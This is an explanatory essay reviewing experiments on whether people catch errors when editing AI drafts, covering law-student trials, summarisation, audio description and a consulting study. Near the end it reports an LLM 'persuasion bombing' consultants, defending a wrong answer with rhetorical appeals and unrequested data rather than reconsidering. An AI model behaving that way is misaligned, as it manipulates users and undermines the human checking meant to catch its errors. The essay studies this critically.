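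Newer systems may produce drafts that need less work. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians compared Epic's drafts with those from two systems their own institution managed, one using GPT-4.1 and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, without knowing which system had written which draft. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, they gave Epic's drafts an average of 2.38 and the others 1.46 and 1.41. They rated the quality of the newer drafts at 4.27 and 4.39 out of five, compared with 2.95 for Epic's. The study covered only 51 selected messages, and the researchers didn't measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe. A draft that seems to need little editing saves time only if the doctor spends less time on it, which also makes her less likely to find any error it still contains.

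## Does AI assistance add errors to law students' and lawyers' work?

The doctors in the patient-message experiments all received a finished draft to edit. In three randomised trials led from the University of Minnesota, law students received an assignment and an AI tool, and chose what to ask it and how much of its answer to use. A student might have the tool write a whole contract and then correct it, or write the contract herself and ask only for a missing clause.

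All three trials include students who worked without AI for at least part of the time, so they can show how AI changes the finished work. They don't measure how many errors the tools made (k) or what share of those errors the students left in (r), because the researchers planted no errors and the tools' own mistakes varied with what each student asked.

### Grades and time with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) tested 59 Minnesota law students and recent graduates in the summer of 2023. Each did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. They drafted a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a contract between a homeowner and a house painter, and an employee handbook page on breaks for pumping breast milk. They also wrote a memo advising a client whether to put an allergen warning on a product.

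The researchers randomly split the students into two groups. One group used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other used it for the handbook and the memo. Each group did the other two tasks without AI. Everyone first watched about two hours of training videos, which advised them to assess a task themselves before asking GPT-4. For each task, one of the researchers graded all the documents without knowing who had written them or who had used GPT-4.

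| Task | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Difference (95% interval) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | +0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) | 24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | +0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) | 32% |
| Handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | +0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) | 21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −0.07 (−0.34 to 0.18) | 12% |

On a four-point scale, only the contract grades improved significantly, by about two-thirds of the step from a B to a B+. Students saved a significant amount of time on all four tasks, with the average complaint taking 122 minutes with GPT-4 and 161 without. The memo, which required students to analyse four court cases, had the smallest time saving and no improvement in grade. The confidence interval for the change in memo grades includes a drop of a third of a grade point, so the trial doesn't rule out that GPT-4 made the memos noticeably worse.

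The main results are overall grades, with no separate score for accuracy, so a well-organised memo that misstates a legal rule could receive the same grade as a clumsy one that states it correctly. GPT-4 also had little chance to invent law, because the researchers supplied the legal elements of the complaint, the main terms of the contract and the cases for the memo. Only the handbook page required students to find the law themselves. We can therefore learn little from these results about invented citations in a brief that begins with legal research.

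The instructions may have affected how carefully students checked their work. Students were told to imagine a client who wanted to keep the bill down, and to stop once they would feel comfortable handing the document to a supervising attorney. They also received a flat payment of $300, so they earned nothing extra by spending longer. In practice, a supervisor might catch some of the remaining errors.

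The oncologists in the study by Chen and colleagues wrote much more similar replies when they edited GPT-4's drafts. The graders of the legal documents noticed no such "cookie cutter" work, although they didn't measure similarity. Choi and colleagues suggest that the students edited GPT-4's output before submitting it. Students who wrote their own prompts may also have received more varied text than the oncologists, who all received the same draft of each reply.

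### Invented content in the finished work

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves relevant legal sources and uses them to write its answer.

The working paper appeared in March 2025. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, 127 students at Minnesota and Michigan took part. Each did two of six assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The assignments were a client email, a legal memo, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate lawsuits, an analysis of a complaint, and a persuasive letter about whether a non-compete clause was enforceable. The graders didn't know which documents students had written with AI.

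Overall quality improved with each tool on four of the six assignments. LawSites, a legal technology blog, reports gains of about 10 to 28 percent with o1-preview and 8 to 15 percent with Vincent AI. Students also finished five of the assignments faster, by 12 to 28 percent with o1-preview and 14 to 37 percent with Vincent AI.

Neither Vincent AI nor o1-preview consistently improved accuracy, and Vincent AI lowered it on one assignment. o1-preview did improve accuracy when students analysed a complaint the researchers gave them. They could check the tool's statements against that one document, much as a radiologist can check a draft against the scan.

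The researchers also counted the hallucinations in the finished work:

| Condition | Hallucinations | Per 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 1.6 |
| Vincent AI | 3 | 1.2 |
| o1-preview | 11 | 4.3 |

The rates are based on 254 documents per condition, the total if all 127 students submitted both documents in each condition. If some documents were missing, the true rates would be a little higher. The rates also don't measure how many documents contained hallucinations, because one document can contain several.

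Four of the hallucinations came from students who weren't supposed to be using AI, so the rate without AI (s) isn't zero. A student can misremember a case or attribute a rule to the wrong court, and some may have used a chatbot against the rules.

The extra hallucinations with o1-preview could be due to chance. The difference from working without AI is 7 in 254, or 2.8 per 100 documents, with a standard error of roughly

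√(11 + 4)/254 ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 per 100. A 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 0.2 fewer hallucinations per 100 documents to 5.7 more. The calculation treats each hallucination as independent, although a student who trusts one invented case may well trust another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

For Vincent AI, the same calculation gives an interval from about 2.4 fewer hallucinations per 100 documents to 1.6 more. The abstract of the published article states that Vincent AI "avoids introducing more hallucinations". The counts of three and four are consistent with that claim, but the trial might not have detected a difference even if students had invented content twice as often with Vincent AI as without it.

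The raw output of legal AI tools can contain far more hallucinations than these documents did. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters without anyone correcting their answers, and found that each hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. The two studies used different tools and questions, so comparing them can't show how many hallucinations the students removed. The students may have caught many, or their assignments may have given the tools few opportunities to hallucinate. On an assignment where the tool hallucinates more, only students who catch many hallucinations would be protected.

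### Figures that changed between versions

Accounts of the trial report different gains in productivity, though none of these figures measures errors. LawSites gives 34 to 140 percent for o1-preview and 38 to 115 percent for Vincent AI. The abstract of the published article gives significant gains of 50 to 130 percent across five of the six tasks. The abstract of the 2025 working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* has the same range, so the change predates the journal version. Leaving out gains that weren't significant could explain why the lower end rose, but probably not why the upper end fell from 140 to 130 percent, so the researchers may have revised the calculation.

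Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* also gives a different number of students for the published article, 137 instead of 127. Clio now sells Vincent AI but has no obvious reason to misstate this number. With 137 students and the same number of hallucinations, the rates would fall slightly, to 4.0 hallucinations per 100 documents with o1-preview, 1.1 with Vincent AI and 1.5 without AI.

### How quality and inventions can rise together

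Work done with o1-preview could get better grades despite containing more hallucinations because most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. These can improve in every document, while invented cases affect only a few.

Suppose graders award up to ten points each for accuracy, analysis, clarity, organisation and professionalism. With AI, each of 100 documents gains half a point on clarity, on organisation and on professionalism, for a total gain of 150 points. If three of the documents also contain an invented case and lose eight points each for accuracy, the gain shrinks by only 24 points. Even if the graders gave those three documents zero instead of 40, the total would still be 30 points higher than without AI.

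Good organisation doesn't make up for a false citation in a court brief. Choi and colleagues recount how a New York lawyer had ChatGPT write a brief and didn't check it. The brief cited several cases that didn't exist, and the judge sanctioned him. According to Clio, a database kept by Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,700 court decisions involving AI-hallucinated material by July 2026. The count doesn't give an error rate for lawyers, because some of these decisions involved people representing themselves and nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem.

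Whether the time saved is worth it also depends on how much harm each hallucination does. Suppose that a document takes two hours without AI, that o1-preview saves 20 percent of that time, and that it really does add 2.8 hallucinations per 100 documents. Dividing the 24 minutes saved by 0.028 gives about 14 hours saved per added hallucination, so AI saves time overall if the average hallucination takes less than that to deal with. A hallucination in an internal memo might take an hour to correct, but one in a court filing can do far more harm. Clio mentions a reported penalty of $109,700 against an Oregon attorney in early 2026.

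Counting only hallucinations can also make a tool look safer than it is. Students produced the fewest hallucinations with Vincent AI, yet their accuracy fell on one assignment. Clio warns that a tool of this type may cite a real case but misstate or exaggerate what the court decided. Someone who only checks that the case exists won't notice. The accuracy scores in *AI-Powered Lawyering* are therefore a better guide to total errors than the hallucination counts, although they show less precisely what went wrong.

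### Students revising their own memos

In the third trial, some of the best work apparently got worse after students revised it with AI. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz published the trial as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* in April 2026. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes it and was written by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper. About 100 second- and third-year Minnesota law students worked on one legal problem in four stages, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro where the researchers allowed AI.

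| Stage | Time limit | Who used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Half the students |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Write a memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the memo | 20 minutes | Everyone |

The problem concerned restrictions that stay with an object when someone sells it. The students with AI were told to upload the sources, read them, check Gemini's summary against them and ask follow-up questions. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, these students finished sooner and wrote summaries that were 50 to 70 percent better than the others'.

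The same students did better on the later memo, although the researchers had expected them to do worse because they had worked less closely with the sources. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz attributes this result to a better understanding of the law. He points out that the advantage disappears once the researchers account for the quality of the earlier summaries.

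That doesn't show that the students understood more. They could consult their own summaries while writing the memo, so a better summary could lead to a better memo even if the student had learned nothing extra. The multiple-choice questions are a better test of understanding because students answered them without notes. The researchers had hypothesized that early AI use would reduce comprehension, but they report that it did not.

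If Gemini's summary misstated an exception to the rule and the student didn't notice, she could also repeat the mistake an hour later in a memo she wrote without AI. An experimenter who examined only that memo would count the mistake as her own. The published accounts give quality scores but don't trace individual mistakes from one stage to the next.

In the final stage, the students wrote a draft and then asked the AI tool to improve it, reversing the usual order. Any mistakes this added were new errors (i). For example, a memo might correctly state that a court "may" enforce a restriction against a later buyer. If the tool changes "may" to "will", the sentence sounds more confident but overstates the law. In the interview, Schwarcz describes AI revisions like this, which subtly change the wording and make it less precise. He adds that writers easily miss ambiguity in their own text because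 they know what they meant.

Weak memos generally improved in the final stage, but some strong ones got worse. Midwest Frontier AI quotes the paper as finding "a modest deterioration" in many cases. Schwarcz suspects that the stronger students were tired after nearly three hours, had too little time and deferred too much to Gemini, but he calls this speculation. Everyone had the same 20 minutes, so the trial can't show whether time pressure was the cause.

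### Could the strong memos have fallen by chance?

Another possible explanation is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by less extreme ones. A memo's score depends partly on its quality and partly on chance, such as getting a generous grader. The highest-scoring memos are more likely to have had good luck and the lowest-scoring ones bad luck, and their revised versions probably won't have as much of either.

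If revision has no effect at all, a memo that first scored x should on average score

m + q(x − m)

the second time, where m is the average score and q is the reliability of the grading, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. The formula assumes that scores vary by the same amount both times. Suppose that the average is 70 and q is 0.8. Memos that first scored 90 will then average 86, and memos that first scored 50 will average 54, although nobody has made any memo better or worse.

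Now suppose AI improves every memo by two points. The strong memos will average 88 and the weak ones 56. The strong memos appear to have lost two points, although AI improved all of them.

Regression to the mean may be smaller here than in a comparison of two different exams, because the students revised the same memo. A student who happened to think of a good argument in the third stage could keep it in the fourth, so the luck that changed between stages would mainly be in the grading. Some of that luck would also carry over if the same grader scored both versions and liked the same features in each. Regression would be larger if different people graded the two versions and often disagreed.

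All the students used AI for the revision, so the study had no comparison group that could have settled the question. The strongest memos in such a group would also have tended to lose points through regression to the mean, so any additional loss in the AI group would probably be due to the tool. The random assignment in the first stage doesn't help, because both groups had the same tool in the last stage. Alternatively, the researchers could have had other graders rescore some of the original memos to see how far high scores fall when the text hasn't changed.

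The spread of scores could be another clue. Regression to the mean doesn't narrow the spread by itself, because as some high scores fall, memos that were unlucky the first time rise to replace them. If the revised memos' scores were less spread out than the originals', revision probably made the memos more alike. But a narrower spread wouldn't show that the strong memos got worse, because the spread also narrows when weak memos improve.

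Schwarcz doesn't mention regression to the mean in the interview, and neither does Minnesota Law's summary or Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. The Law360 article reports that the stronger memos "regressed", but only in the sense that they got worse. Schwarcz's account of lost precision is plausible, and comparing individual sentences before and after revision could support it, but the score changes alone don't establish that AI damaged good work.

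### Did GPT-4 really help weaker students most?

Choi and colleagues allowed for regression to the mean in one check. They compared how well a student's grade on one unaided task predicted her grade on another task, done either with or without GPT-4. Regression affects both predictions, so any further narrowing of the gap between strong and weak students should come from GPT-4.

When students wrote the complaint without GPT-4, those who scored one grade point higher on another task scored an average of 0.66 points higher on the complaint. With GPT-4, that gap was only 0.16 points. For the contract, the gap was 0.56 points without GPT-4 and 0.19 with it. Choi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 helped weaker students more on these two tasks, but they found no such effect on the handbook or the memo.

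But Choi and colleagues predicted the two groups' complaint grades from different tasks. For students who wrote the complaint without GPT-4, the researchers used the contract grade. The other students had used GPT-4 for both the complaint and the contract, so the researchers used their handbook and memo grades instead. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed each task predicts the others equally well.

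Their own figures make the evidence that GPT-4 helped weaker students most less secure than the large difference between 0.66 and 0.16 suggests. Among students who wrote both the handbook page and the memo without AI, a one-point difference on the memo went with a difference of only 0.01 on the handbook page. If handbook and memo grades generally predict grades on other work poorly, they would also have predicted the complaint grades poorly, even if GPT-4 had helped every student equally.

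An earlier study by Choi and Schwarcz found a more extreme pattern in law exams. With GPT-4, the weakest students gained about 45 percentile points and the best lost about 20. Some of that could also be regression to the mean, if students were ranked by an earlier exam on which some did unusually well or badly. With o1-preview and Vincent AI, according to Schwarcz, high performers improved too. Newer tools may therefore harm good students' work less, but revising one's own finished memo in 20 minutes is also a different task from writing a document with AI from the start.

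### From students to practising lawyers

All three trials tested students or recent graduates, whom Schwarcz considers good stand-ins for first- or second-year lawyers. He would like to repeat the research with experienced lawyers but hasn't had the money. He estimates he would need about 100 of them for three hours each.

Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to benefit more from AI because much of their job is already judging other people's drafts. Yet in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026), he writes that correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, or has produced worse results than people achieve alone, particularly for highly skilled lawyers. He gives no figures, and the students in the 2024 trial were faster with GPT-4 on every task. He also thinks newer tools have changed this.

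Experienced lawyers could be better at catching errors and still gain less from AI. Suppose an AI tool makes one error per document. A junior lawyer makes 0.8 errors per document when she works alone and leaves in half of the tool's errors when she edits its draft. A senior lawyer makes 0.2 errors alone and leaves in 30 percent of the tool's. If neither adds new errors while editing, AI lowers the junior's average from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises the senior's from 0.2 to 0.3.

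Hallucinations were very rare in the documents that Schwarcz and colleagues collected. A similar trial with practising lawyers might therefore need about 1,500 documents per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a hallucination rate twice as high with AI as without it. Researchers could use far fewer documents if they planted one false citation in every draft.

The result would depend on what kind of false citation they planted. A lawyer could catch every invented case by looking up the case names in a legal database. She would still miss real cases that don't support the argument unless she read them, and misquotations unless she compared them with the original.

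## What do students, novices and consultants keep from a faulty draft?

Readers can check a short summary against the source text alone, without a legal database. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) compared summaries that people wrote from scratch with summaries they made by correcting a draft. The errors in the drafts were natural, not inserted by the researchers.

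### Correcting machine summaries

The researchers hired 72 freelancers through Upwork, all with experience in writing, journalism or communication. Each person summarised ten texts of about 230 words. Half the participants got British news articles, and half got posts from the forum Reddit in which people confess to an embarrassing mistake.

A third of the participants wrote without a draft. Another third edited summaries by Pegasus, then among the best AI summarisers. The rest edited summaries by people, either the post's author or the journalist who wrote the article. The researchers didn't tell participants whether a person or a machine had written the draft. Online workers then rated all the summaries on a seven-point scale.

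For the Reddit posts, raters preferred the summaries written from scratch to the edited AI drafts (p = 0.03) and to the edited human drafts (p < 0.01). For the news articles, the summaries written from scratch again had the highest average, but the differences in overall quality weren't significant. Editing improved the drafts in every condition.

Raters also scored accuracy and coverage separately. A summary could get at most five points for accuracy if it included anything that the text contradicted or didn't mention. On news articles, people who edited AI drafts scored significantly lower on coverage than people who wrote from scratch, meaning their summaries more often left out important information. People who edited human drafts scored significantly lower on accuracy. Their lower accuracy scores may be partly an artefact of the existing collection the articles came from, which uses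 each article's opening sentence as the human "summary" and removes it from the text. A true fact in that sentence could therefore count against a summary if the rest of the article didn't mention it.

The accuracy results for Reddit are unclear. The paper reports one test with no difference between the three conditions (p = 0.48), but it also lists the summaries written from scratch as significantly more accurate than both kinds of edited summary (p = 0.01). The second result may refer to coverage, where the conditions did differ.

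In two of the paper's examples, natural errors survived editing. Pegasus summarised an article about a footballer's move to Barcelona and added that the club had paid "an undisclosed fee", although the article doesn't mention a fee. The editor deleted a sentence about an injured player but kept that phrase. Another summary of the same article gives the fee as 40 million euros, so the phrase was apparently false as well as unsupported. In the other example, a man at a pirate show asks for a photo with another visitor, whom he mistakes for an actor. Both the AI draft and the edited version call the visitor a pirate.

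The person who summarised the pirate story from scratch got this right. The football summary written from scratch avoided a false statement but left out the names of the player and the club he joined. The researchers printed these examples to illustrate the conditions, and two examples can't show how often errors survived.

Faulty drafts can also slow people down. People took significantly longer to edit Reddit posters' own summaries than to write new ones or edit the AI drafts. Many of the posters' summaries were badly written or included details that weren't in the post. Lai and colleagues partly blame inaccurate drafts for the poor results on Reddit, but the inaccurate drafts they describe are these human ones. Editing AI summaries of news appeared faster than writing from scratch, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.11).

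How much participants edited a draft had almost no relation to its quality. Some rewrote everything in their own style, and others changed little whatever they received. One participant who edited human-written news summaries reported deferring to the information in the draft and not adding "anything major". This participant didn't know who had written the draft, so the remark fits anchoring at least as well as automation bias.

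Half of the people who summarised news said they lacked background knowledge, for example about cricket, compared with 8 percent of those who summarised Reddit posts. Lai and colleagues think a draft helps such people because they can edit it without understanding the whole article. But they are also less able to notice where the draft misstates the article.

Pegasus is several generations old, and current LLMs write much better summaries, so the number of errors per draft in this experiment is a poor guide to today's drafts. People may well still edit according to their personal style rather than what the draft needs.

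### Better and worse drafts of the same video

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) varied the quality of AI drafts of audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind and partially sighted people what is happening on screen. Thirty people aged 22 to 35, none of whom had written audio description before, each worked on five videos of about two minutes. They described one video from scratch, edited weaker AI drafts for two and edited better ones for the other two.

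The researchers made the weaker drafts by telling an AI model to describe the scene. For the better drafts, they also gave it professional guidelines, the soundtrack's transcript and the descriptions of earlier scenes. The researchers did not insert errors into either kind of draft. Participants wrote from scratch for only two cooking videos, because harder videos would have taken too long.

| | From scratch | Weaker draft | Better draft |
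|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per video (easier videos) | 38 | 30 | 14 |
| Self-rated workload out of 100 (easier videos) | 42 | 37 | 29 |
| Deleted clips per session (all videos) | – | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Included the baking powder (one cooking video) | 14 of 16 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 8 |

The last row concerns an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which was shown prominently on screen in one cooking video but left out of both AI drafts. People who edited either draft omitted it more often than those who wrote from scratch. The rate was 37.5 percent with the better draft and 83 percent with the weaker one, compared with 12.5 percent from scratch. For this omission, the experiment measured both how often editors kept it and how often people made it without a draft.

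The numbers are small. The difference between the weaker draft and writing from scratch is statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.004), but the difference for the better draft is not (p ≈ 0.29). The researchers also seem to have chosen this instruction after looking at the edits, so the evidence is weaker than the first p-value suggests.

The researchers suggest that people with the weaker draft overlooked the baking powder because they had so much else to correct. Across all videos, 83 percent of the clips deleted from the weaker drafts repeated something in a nearby clip. But nearly two-thirds of those deletions came from one video about neuroscience. In the cooking video with the baking powder, the two drafts had 24 clips each and almost the same number of words. Extra clutter may therefore explain less of the difference than the researchers think.

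Most editors of the better drafts left in the subtle errors that the researchers traced. In an origami video, the draft's instruction was to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the person on screen turned it 90. Only one of 13 editors corrected this. With so few editors, the share of similar novices who would leave it in could be anywhere from about 67 to 99 percent. In the neuroscience video, the draft described a circle as being around the centre of the whole neuron, when it was around the centre of one part. Two of 15 editors revised that sentence, and one of the two only removed the word "center".

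Editors did correct a claim that someone folded the paper diagonally when the fold was horizontal. A viewer can see the direction of a fold in a single frame, but has to compare the paper before and after to judge an angle. None of the 55 clips that people deleted from the better drafts was false, so an experimenter who looked only at deletions might have concluded that these drafts contained no errors.

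Nobody described the origami or neuroscience video from scratch, so the experiment can't show whether novices without a draft would have got the angle right. Some might have written only "turn the paper", which is less helpful but true. A draft can lead an editor to accept a precise claim that she wouldn't have written herself.

The drafts also affected how people worded their own additions. A weaker draft for a clip from the animated film *Tangled* called Rapunzel "the woman". One participant noticed that the draft never mentioned her hiding and added a sentence about it, but repeated the draft's mistake of calling her "the woman".

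Some participants introduced errors of their own. One draft described fritters with chili sauce, a detail from the video's web page, which the editors couldn't see. The video showed only an unidentified red sauce, and one participant changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup". Another wrote that a character was "afraid that he may wake up at any moment", which isn't visible on screen. Traditional guidelines would count this as an error because they tell describers not to interpret, but some recent research suggests that interpretation can help the audience.

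The researchers didn't score the finished descriptions, so these cases don't give the total number of errors in each arm. The better drafts saved about 24 minutes per easy video. That could justify a missing ingredient if the video would otherwise have no description, but not for someone trying to follow the recipe.

### Fewer misspellings and an unknown number of false claims

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, used a spelling checker to compare three ways of writing. Such a checker would not flag "turn the paper 45 degrees", even if the angle were wrong. They recruited 379 people through Prolific, a site for research participants, to write an argumentative essay or a short story of 200 to 250 words.

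Some participants wrote independently, so the study included writing from scratch. Others wrote the text themselves and could have ChatGPT polish it. In the third mode, ChatGPT wrote the first draft, and the participant asked for changes and decided what went into the final text. Nobody planted errors in the drafts.

The checker, LanguageTool, found significantly fewer grammar and spelling mistakes with either kind of AI help, in both essays and stories. An LLM's draft has fewer misspellings than most people's own writing, so people who edit one will usually end up with fewer misspellings even if they correct nothing. The result is therefore weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the draft.

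One of the essay questions was whether governments should tax junk food. ChatGPT's draft might, for example, cite a nonexistent study in which such a tax cut childhood obesity by 40 percent. LanguageTool would count no errors if the participant kept that sentence, but one if she replaced it with "I dont know of any evidence", because of the missing apostrophe. Li and colleagues also compared the coherence of the texts using an automatic measure and found no significant difference, but they didn't count false statements.

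Li and colleagues asked participants whether they would take responsibility if critics found deceptive content, such as misinformation, in their text. For both essays and stories, people who had started from ChatGPT's draft were less willing than people who had written independently. Starting from a draft could therefore make writers feel they have less at stake. In the model by Huang and colleagues, people with less at stake check less, but Li and colleagues didn't measure checking.

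The comparison between the three modes isn't fully randomised. Each participant chose between $3 for writing independently and a random amount, from $1.50 to $4.50, for writing with one kind of AI help. People who chose the help may have been less confident writers or received a better offer. The researchers adjusted for confidence, payment and other characteristics, but the groups could still differ in ways the study didn't record.

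### What students do with chatbot text

Counting edits has a similar problem. Woo, Yu and Guo (2025), in *Exploring EFL Secondary Students' AI-generated Text Editing While Composition Writing*, recorded the screens of students learning English as a foreign language at seven Hong Kong secondary schools. The students had at least 30 minutes to work on a 500-word article and could combine their own sentences with text from chatbots. No comparison group wrote from scratch, and the researchers did not plant errors or count those in the finished articles.

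The 25 recordings analysed contained 266 edits. The most common was inserting AI text, which 22 students did a total of 68 times. Thirteen students deleted AI text without replacing it (58 times), and 12 replaced it with their own words (44 times). About half the students never deleted AI text without replacing it.

Woo and colleagues conclude that students use chatbots less passively than many people assume. The recordings support this, but a student can edit actively and still keep every error. The researchers' example of a deletion is a student removing the heading "Introduction", which doesn't affect the article's accuracy. Another student's article, written partly with AI, names Jackie Chan, Robert Downey Jr. and Helen Mirren as tai chi practitioners. The edit categories can't show whether the student checked this. An experimenter could measure checking by planting one false name in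 every student's draft and counting how many students look it up.

In *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, Saumure and Meyer planted a change in tone rather than a factual error. Like the law students who revised their own memos, participants wrote first, in this case a message expressing an opinion. They then saw a ChatGPT revision that was more positive or more negative. The revisions substantially influenced what people wrote, and those who had started with a negative opinion resisted less. A writer who accepts a warmer review than she meant to give misstates her opinion, even if every fact in the review is right.

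### A business case with a misleading answer

In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group took part in an experiment with GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* that GPT-4 improved the quality of the consultants' work on 18 tasks, such as developing ideas for a new product. About half the consultants instead had to analyse figures and interviews about a business problem and write a recommendation.

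Mollick, one of the researchers, explains in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that they chose this problem to exploit GPT-4's blind spots, so that it would give a wrong but convincing answer. GPT-4 still made the error itself, so the design falls between planted and natural errors. The study included a group that worked from scratch, but the consultants with GPT-4 wrote their own prompts instead of receiving a finished draft.

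| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a guide to prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rated coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants without AI were correct 84 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for the two AI groups together. The paper's abstract describes consultants with AI as 19 percent less likely to be correct, but the difference is 19 percentage points, or about 22 percent.

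The harm is unlikely to be due to chance. A rough 95 percent interval for the loss runs from 3 to 23 percentage points with GPT-4 alone, and from 13 to 35 with the guide. It is less clear that the guide made things worse. The loss was 11 points larger with the guide, but the interval for that difference runs from about 1 point smaller to 23 points larger. If the guide did harm, it may have done so by encouraging consultants to rely on GPT-4 for more of the work.

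Each recommendation was either right or wrong, so the groups can be compared directly. Without AI, 84 percent of recommendations were right, compared with 60 to 71 percent among consultants who used GPT-4. If GPT-4 had given all of those consultants the wrong answer, they would have had to reject it 84 percent of the time to match the unaided group. Some may never have seen the wrong answer, because GPT-4's output depended on what they asked. If so, those who did see it must have accepted it more often than these figures suggest.

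The consultants with GPT-4 saved about 50 minutes for every additional wrong recommendation, with or without the guide. A consultancy could hardly repair a bad strategy in that time. But these figures apply to a task designed so that skilled people would consistently outperform GPT-4. Mollick quotes the paper's remark that such a task was difficult to design because GPT-4 was surprisingly capable. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a convincing answer is wrong, but not how often that happens in consulting.

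*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a later study of how 244 consultants from the same firm tried to check the LLM's answers. The two AI groups above also totaled 244, so these are probably the same people. When consultants challenged its analysis, the LLM used appeals to logic, credibility and emotion to defend its original answer more forcefully, instead of reconsidering it. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the replies could also overwhelm the user with data and analyses they hadn't asked for.

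These consultants sensibly questioned the answer instead of accepting it, but they put their questions to the LLM that had made the mistake. A longer defence from the same LLM can look like new evidence even when it rests on the same misreading of the figures. A consultant might therefore notice an error and then lose confidence in her own diagnosis.

Lifshitz, who co-wrote the study, draws a sweeping conclusion in an MIT Sloan article: "The entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." If the 244 are the same consultants, about 65 percent of them still reached the right answer, so human checking hadn't failed completely. They could also consult the company's figures and the interviews without asking the LLM. To test the replies' effect directly, researchers could randomly give some consultants an LLM that answers every challenge with a brief recalculation.

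### What each experiment counted as an error

These experiments differ in what they measured as much as in who took part.

| Experiment | Scratch arm | Errors in the AI text | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Yes | Natural | Ratings of accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality |
| *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* | Cooking videos only | Natural | Reasons for edits, and what happened to selected errors |
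| Li and colleagues | Yes | Natural | Grammar and spelling mistakes |
| Woo and colleagues | No | Natural | Types of edit |
| Saumure and Meyer | No, everyone wrote first and then saw a revision | Planted change of tone | Influence of the revision on the message |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Yes | Natural, on a problem chosen to produce them | Share of correct recommendations |

The choice between writing from scratch and editing an AI draft matters even for a single paragraph. In an invented example, a report says that a council will close a library in May unless it finds £40,000. A student's AI draft gives the month as March and leaves out the condition. She changes "will close" to "is going to close", keeps both errors, and adds that residents are furious, which the report doesn't mention.

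Her version keeps two errors from the draft, the wrong month and the missing condition, and adds an unsupported claim about residents. A grammar checker would find none of these errors. Someone counting edits would record two, neither of which corrected anything. On the scale that Lai and colleagues used, the summary could get at most five out of seven for accuracy, as could a summary with only one false statement. A grader who marked only whether the student had understood that the library might stay open would count the whole paragraph as one wrong answer.

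The results of these experiments can't be averaged into a single effect of editing, because editing looks better when measured by grammar and spelling but worse when measured by the share of correct recommendations on a misleading problem. When consultants used GPT-4, graders found their recommendations more coherent, but fewer of those same recommendations were correct. If the researchers had rated only coherence, they would have reported that GPT-4 helped.

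## Do time pressure and fluent wording make editors miss more?

The consultants who used GPT-4 may have been wrong more often because they hurried, or because GPT-4's polished wording made a bad analysis look sound. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers varied neither the deadline nor the polish. They would have needed to give people drafts with the same errors and change only the time available or only the wording.

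### What a deadline does to checking

Checking a statement against its source takes time, and accepting it takes none. Suppose that a draft letter contains N statements, that an editor needs c minutes to check one, and that she corrects an error in a checked statement with probability h. If she has T minutes and picks statements at random, the retention rate is

r = 1 − h·T/(c·N),

as long as she doesn't run out of statements before she runs out of time. With 20 statements, half a minute per check and h = 0.9, an editor with ten minutes can check everything and leaves 10 percent of the errors. With four minutes, she checks eight statements and leaves 64 percent. A sensible editor would do better than this by starting with the doses and dates.

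Her letter looks equally complete in both cases. Someone who writes from scratch and runs out of time has an unfinished letter, so she will probably omit things rather than state something false. A deadline can therefore raise the scratch-arm error rate (s) as well as r. It counts against editing only if it adds more errors to edited documents than to those written from scratch.

### Experiments with a clock

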